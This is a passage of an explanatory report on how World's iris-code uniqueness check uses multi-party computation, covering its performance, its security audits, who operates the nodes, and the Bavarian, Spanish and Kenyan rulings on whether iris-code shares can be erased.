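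World's announcement gives a much lower figure for AMPC, up to 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" per second on the same type of hardware. Most of the difference probably arises because World counts comparisons of people rather than codes. Comparing two people takes 62 code comparisons, one for each of 31 rotations of both eyes, so the benchmark's 1,984 codes represent 32 people. Dividing the benchmark's 4.29 billion code comparisons per second by 62 gives 69 million comparisons of people per second, reasonably close to World's figure. World does not explain the remaining gap, but a working service does more than compare codes.

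At 50 million comparisons per second, checking one newcomer against 18 million people takes about 0.4 seconds. With a billion users it would take 20 seconds, and the system could register only three people a minute unless World added hardware. This slowdown is the main argument for using a graph search despite its occasional errors.

Speed also depends on the connections between nodes, so Bloemen and colleagues expected the nodes to share a data centre. In *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE*, Ha, Hanrot and colleagues (2026) estimate that the benchmark took more than 40 rounds of messages and 81 GB of traffic per node. The 81 GB is consistent with the 21 bytes per comparison that Bloemen and colleagues report for finding the signs only if it counts one eye per person. Traffic for both eyes would be about twice as high.

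### Other ways to compare hidden codes

The closest earlier system was Janus, designed to stop people from registering twice for humanitarian aid. Bloemen and colleagues calculate that its version based on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, made about 400 comparisons per second. Their own protocol made 690,000 per second with one processor core per node, using codes six times as long.

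The gap comes partly from different assumptions about trust. World's protocol is fast because it uses three nodes and assumes that at most one is dishonest, which makes dot products efficient. Janus's MPC version used two parties and made only about 50 comparisons per second. A third version of Janus ran inside a protected area of a processor and checked 8,000 people in 50 milliseconds, but it relied on hardware protections that researchers have repeatedly broken.

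Homomorphic encryption has improved since then, though results vary widely. TACEO had rejected it partly because one encrypted iris code would be about 37 MB. Karakosta and colleagues, using World's open-source iris software and an older graphics card, needed about five minutes to compare one pair of codes in 31 rotations. At that speed, checking one eye against 18 million people would take about 170 years. The encrypted distances were almost identical to those computed without encryption.

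Ha and colleagues at the encryption company Cryptolab came much closer to a usable system. They compared 32 eyes with 114,688 registered codes in about 1.8 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards. One of the main ways they reduced the computation was to adjust the scores so that mismatches fell close to zero, and add them in groups of 16. A match still stood out in the total, so the slowest step of the encrypted calculation had to run only once per group. The database was 37 times smaller than the one in the MPC benchmark, but the test used far fewer chips, and cheaper ones. Ha and colleagues consider the performance comparable once they account for price.

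Their design splits the decryption key instead of the codes. A chosen number of key holders must cooperate to decrypt anything, and adding more holders barely slows the search. The key holders exchange only hundreds of kilobytes, so they can work in different places. Anyone could repeat the encrypted calculation to check it, and the designers suggest the encrypted database could be public.

Publishing the encrypted data would be risky because people cannot change their irises, and anyone could keep a copy until the key leaked or the encryption failed. The design also leaves the masks readable, as World's first MPC system did. For now, the design is a promising prototype. Its strongest advantage over World's system is that trust can practically be spread among more than three parties.

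### Cheating nodes and repeat registrations

World's protocol offers only semi-honest security, which means its guarantees hold if every node follows the instructions and does not pool its shares with others. A node that breaks the rules can change the answer. In the multiplication example, if node 3 reported 9 instead of 8, the result would be 4 instead of 3, and the other nodes could not detect the change. A dishonest node could let someone register twice or turn an honest person away this way.

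TACEO investigated protocols that detect this kind of cheating. It estimated that one common method would increase communication about eightfold for the 16-bit calculations, and by more for single-bit calculations. World decided against adding this overhead.

Comparing iris codes correctly does not guarantee that each person registers only once. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a person who starts two registrations at the same time. Neither code is in the database yet, so both checks correctly find no match, and the person receives two credentials. World's design partly prevents this by comparing the new codes in each batch with one another. It would also have to ensure that each batch is in the database before the next search begins, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in World's published protocol that establishes this.

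The paper also describes an attack in which someone passes the check with a real code but has a blank one stored in its place, and can then register again. World says it stores the same shares it used in the check, which should prevent the swap if the nodes do so correctly.

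## Who holds the shares, and whether splitting a code counts as deleting it

Stealing iris codes from World's system would be easier than falsifying a uniqueness check. The operators of any two of the three nodes could secretly combine copies of their shares and recover every registered code. Their nodes could still follow the protocol exactly, so the third node would detect nothing. Privacy therefore depends on who the operators are, how independent they are and how well they secure their machines.

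### What three audits covered

World's developers hired Least Authority to review the MPC software three times.

| Report | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Two-node software, before launch | The protocol's design and the software's tests |
| November 2024 | Three-node software and the conversion from two nodes | Servers, deployment and most of the connection between users and nodes |
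| February 2025 | Changes since the second review | Unchanged code, the package for ordinary processors and the next version |

For the first report, Least Authority compared the code with World's description of the protocol and found no mismatch. But the protocol had no formal specification and no security proof, so the two reviewers had to assume the design was secure. The software also sent queries containing shares without encrypting them. World was not yet using the software and planned to add encryption in a second version.

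The two-node system that launched the next month protected less than World's description suggests. BayLDA (2025), a decision by Bavaria's data protection authority, describes the system using slides from World. The Orb still sent each new iris code whole over an encrypted connection, and both node operators received it in readable form. They compared it with their stored shares and split it only if the person passed. The system hid the codes of earlier users, but either operator could have kept copies of new ones. World later listed "eliminating the need to submit iris codes" among AMPC's improvements, which fits this account.

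In the second review, Least Authority found no error in how the three-node code did the comparison, but it did find a mistake in the cipher that generated random numbers and encrypted traffic between nodes. While investigating it, World's developers found a second mistake, which had kept the cipher's counter at zero. If the counter does not advance, the cipher repeats its output, which can expose the data it hides. The developers fixed both mistakes, but the practical effect of the second is unclear.

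The reviewers worried more about the semi-honest assumption. They warned that one malicious node was enough to compromise the entire protocol, and an intruder can take over an honest operator's machine. A thief who only copies one node's shares still learns nothing. The reviewers suggested either a protocol that tolerates malicious nodes or some way of enforcing correct behaviour, such as proofs or protected hardware. World's developers said they were considering protected hardware.

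The World Foundation and Tools for Humanity, two closely connected organisations, were to run two of the three nodes, so together they could have recovered every code without the third operator. All the nodes also ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The reviewers recommended more independent operators, a choice of cloud providers and a separate audit of the deployment.

The third review, a two-week check by one reviewer from Least Authority, was not that audit. The reviewer examined 297 sets of changes, found no problems and made two suggestions. The review excluded the package for ordinary processors, yet one of the suggestions concerns code in that package, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly the new graph search was covered. All three reviews predate the current operators, and there appears to be no public audit of the machines those operators use.

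### The operators since 2025

World replaced the related operators when it launched AMPC in 2025. Crowdfund Insider named four organisations:

- Nethermind, the company that also stores World App's backups
- the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany
- KAIST, a South Korean research university
- the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley

World stated that neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity was still a party to the computation.

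This is a substantial improvement if the four organisations control their own nodes. Anyone who wanted the codes would have to persuade or break into two outside institutions, probably in different countries. A court order against one operator would produce only shares that are useless on their own. An operator would add little protection if it only lent its name to a server run by World's staff.

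It is not obvious how the four named organisations fit a three-node protocol. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, also described a split into three pieces, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*. Two of them may share a node, or one may have a supporting role. It is unclear which of the four hold shares, who pays them and what contracts bind them.

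The location of the machines is also unclear. If the nodes are in the same data centre, as Bloemen and colleagues expected, a cloud provider that hosted two of them might be able to combine their shares without either operator knowing. Nethermind's two roles are a smaller concern, because the backups it stores contain all the shares of the users they cover, although Nethermind should be unable to decrypt them.

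The list of operators may change again. TACEO now offers a network in which groups of independent operators, including Nethermind, perform private computations. In its launch article, TACEO describes the network's identity-matching service as "in active integration", so World's uniqueness check may eventually move there. TACEO already runs another service for World, but it handles credentials and logins and does not appear to compare irises.

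### Are the shares safe from quantum computers?

World calls AMPC "quantum secure". Like the earlier claim of "Perfect Secrecy", this is true of a single stored share, because no computer can extract the code from one share alone.

Shares have weaker protection in transit. In the system that Least Authority reviewed in 2024, the sender encrypted each share with the recipient's public key, using a "sealed box" from the libsodium library. Sealed boxes rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Someone who recorded two of a person's encrypted shares today might decrypt them decades later and reconstruct the iris code. The nodes also agreed on keys with each other by Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which has the same weakness.

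Such an attack is a distant prospect, but BayLDA assumed that the data would need protection for about 80 years.

A more ordinary weakness was that anyone with access to a node's server could request its private key. The reviewers saw no immediate danger, since anyone with that access could already read the node's shares, but they recommended storing the key more safely. World had not made this change by November 2024, though its developers planned to replace the outdated package they used to access libsodium. It is unclear whether they have done so, or whether the replacement resists quantum attacks.

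### Deleted, or only split?

In May 2024, World converted its stored iris codes into shares and announced that it had deleted the originals. The Foundation gave BayLDA two dates for this, 8 May and 15 May. BayLDA had not yet been able to verify the deletion when it made its decision.

If the deletion took place, the claim is correct in a narrow sense, because the database no longer contained a readable code that a thief could copy. But splitting a code destroys no information, and the system can still recognise a returning person, so little has changed for someone who wants World to keep no record of their irises.

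The conversion also ended users' right to deletion. World originally refused to delete iris codes because people could then register again. From 2 April 2024, users could cancel their World ID and have the code deleted after a six-month wait, which kept them from immediately registering again. The option ended on 8 May, about five weeks after it began and before any of the waiting periods could have run out. In October, the Foundation told BayLDA that the shares were not personal data and that it therefore had no duty to delete them.

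By then, World's developers had added a deletion function to the three-node software, and Least Authority found no problems with it in the third review. To erase a person's iris code beyond recovery, at least two of the three nodes have to delete their shares and any backup copies.

To honour a deletion request, World must also know which entry belongs to the person making it. It could store an identifier with each entry, or ask the person to return to an Orb so that the nodes can search for a match. Either method would connect people with their shares, which makes it harder to argue that the shares are anonymous.

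### The Bavarian decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so people can demand deletion of the shares only if the shares count as personal data. BayLDA handled the case for the whole EU because the Foundation's only EU subsidiary is in Munich. It opened the investigation in April 2023 and issued the decision in December 2024.

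The Foundation argued that even complete iris codes were not personal data. It said that it did not link them to names or World IDs, that nobody could rebuild an iris from them, and that outsiders had neither an Orb nor the software to compute matching codes. BayLDA replied that data can be personal without a name if it singles someone out, which is the purpose of an iris code. It considered it irrelevant whether an iris could be rebuilt from the code, and noted that an attacker would need only a similar code.

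BayLDA also made a weaker supporting argument, that the Foundation could compute iris codes from good photographs on social media, but it cited no test. The Foundation plausibly objected that ordinary photographs lack the necessary resolution and infrared light. It also said, less convincingly, that its algorithm was not public, though World has released a version as open-source software. BayLDA's main argument does not depend on either point.

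BayLDA gave two kinds of reasons for treating the shares as personal data too. One kind was specific to the 2024 arrangement. The two nodes belonged to German subsidiaries of the Foundation and Tools for Humanity, and both companies had to follow the Foundation's instructions. BayLDA compared this to one organisation keeping two databases and assigning an employee to each. The contracts imposed a penalty for combining shares, but the Foundation could waive it. Both databases were also on AWS, whose standard contract had no such penalty.

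The other reason would apply no matter who the operators were. The Foundation used the shares to check whether a particular person had already registered, and BayLDA considered it contradictory to call data anonymous while using it to recognise people. It described the split as pseudonymisation at most, which means the data can no longer be linked to a person without additional information but is still personal data.

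BayLDA reprimanded the Foundation for storing readable codes until May 2024. It named multi-party computation (MPC) among the methods that could protect biometric data adequately if well designed and implemented, but postponed a technical examination of World's system. A secure MPC system could therefore satisfy the law's security requirements while still holding data that people have a right to delete.

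### Can World allow deletion and still prevent repeat registrations?

The Foundation warned that a right to erasure would defeat the purpose of World ID. Someone banned from a website for abuse could delete their iris code, register again and return with a new World ID.

BayLDA answered that a person who leaves and later registers again still has only one valid World ID at a time. For bans, it suggested that World could ask the connected services whether they had blocked the departing user and keep the code only if one of them had. This is less intrusive than keeping everyone's code forever, but services would need a new way to report bans, and World would learn something about where a departing user had been active.

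BayLDA also objected to the legal basis for keeping the codes. World asked for consent to check a newcomer, but relied on its own "legitimate interest" to store the code and compare it with later registrations. BayLDA required explicit consent for this as well. The main orders, which apply to both codes and shares, set these deadlines, counted from the day the decision becomes final:

| Deadline | Order |
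|---|---|
| One week | Erase codes and shares collected from 24 July 2023 to 13 December 2024 |
| One week | Stop storing and comparing codes and shares until the consent and erasure procedures comply |
| One month | Give people a way to have their data erased |
| Two months | Obtain explicit consent for storage and later comparisons |

If the Foundation ignored every order, the penalty payments would total €440,000, though BayLDA reserved the right to impose fines as well. The erasure order covers data collected "in the context of the activities" of the Munich subsidiary. BayLDA found that the subsidiary was closely involved in designing and running the whole system, so the order might also cover data from people who registered outside Europe.

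### The appeal and the law since then

None of the deadlines starts until the decision is final. The Foundation had already said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024). No court ruling on the appeal appears to be public, and BayLDA's annual report, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), has no section on the case.

Kieran responded publicly that the decision concerned an old process, since discontinued, in which World stored irises in a database. This addresses the reprimand for storing readable codes, but not the orders about shares. The change of operators gives World a better argument, because BayLDA acknowledged that its assessment might differ if an independent third party handled some of the shares on its own authority. Whether the 2025 operators meet that description depends on their contracts. Even if they do, BayLDA's argument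 about the purpose of the shares would still apply.

EU law has since become somewhat more favourable to World. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when data counts as personal in *EDPS v SRB*, a case unrelated to World. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines that follow the judgment. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. An operator with a single share could argue that it holds only random numbers.

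That argument would fail under the draft guidelines if the operator processes the shares on the Foundation's behalf. The data would then be assessed from the Foundation's position, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The Foundation would have to show that it cannot realistically identify anyone through the shares, even though the system tells people apart every day. The law is still in dispute. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) describes how the European Commission proposed its own reading of the judgment and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected it.

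### Spain and Kenya

Spain's data protection authority suspended World's data collection in March 2024, and the National Court upheld the suspension. According to the law firm Letslaw, one of the authority's reasons was that users could not withdraw their consent. That reason concerns erasure only indirectly, and the suspension was a precaution that did not settle whether codes or shares are anonymous. The Foundation described its halt in Spain as temporary. *Iris-scanning crypto project Worldcoin ordered to delete all collected data* (Escudé Macià, 2024) reported that the Bavarian order also required World to delete the data it had collected in Spain. This requirement, too, takes effect only once the decision is final.

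Kenya's High Court went further than Spain's authority. CoinGeek's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease biometric data collection* reported that the court ordered World to delete all user data and stop collecting biometric data from Kenyans. The court also barred World from using tokens to induce people to consent. Two advocacy groups, Katiba Institute and the Kenyan section of the International Commission of Jurists, had brought the case.

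The reported ruling does not address whether shares are anonymous, but complying with it raises that question. To delete Kenyans' shares without erasing everyone else's, World would need to know which entries came from Kenya, and if it can tell, its records contain more than random numbers.
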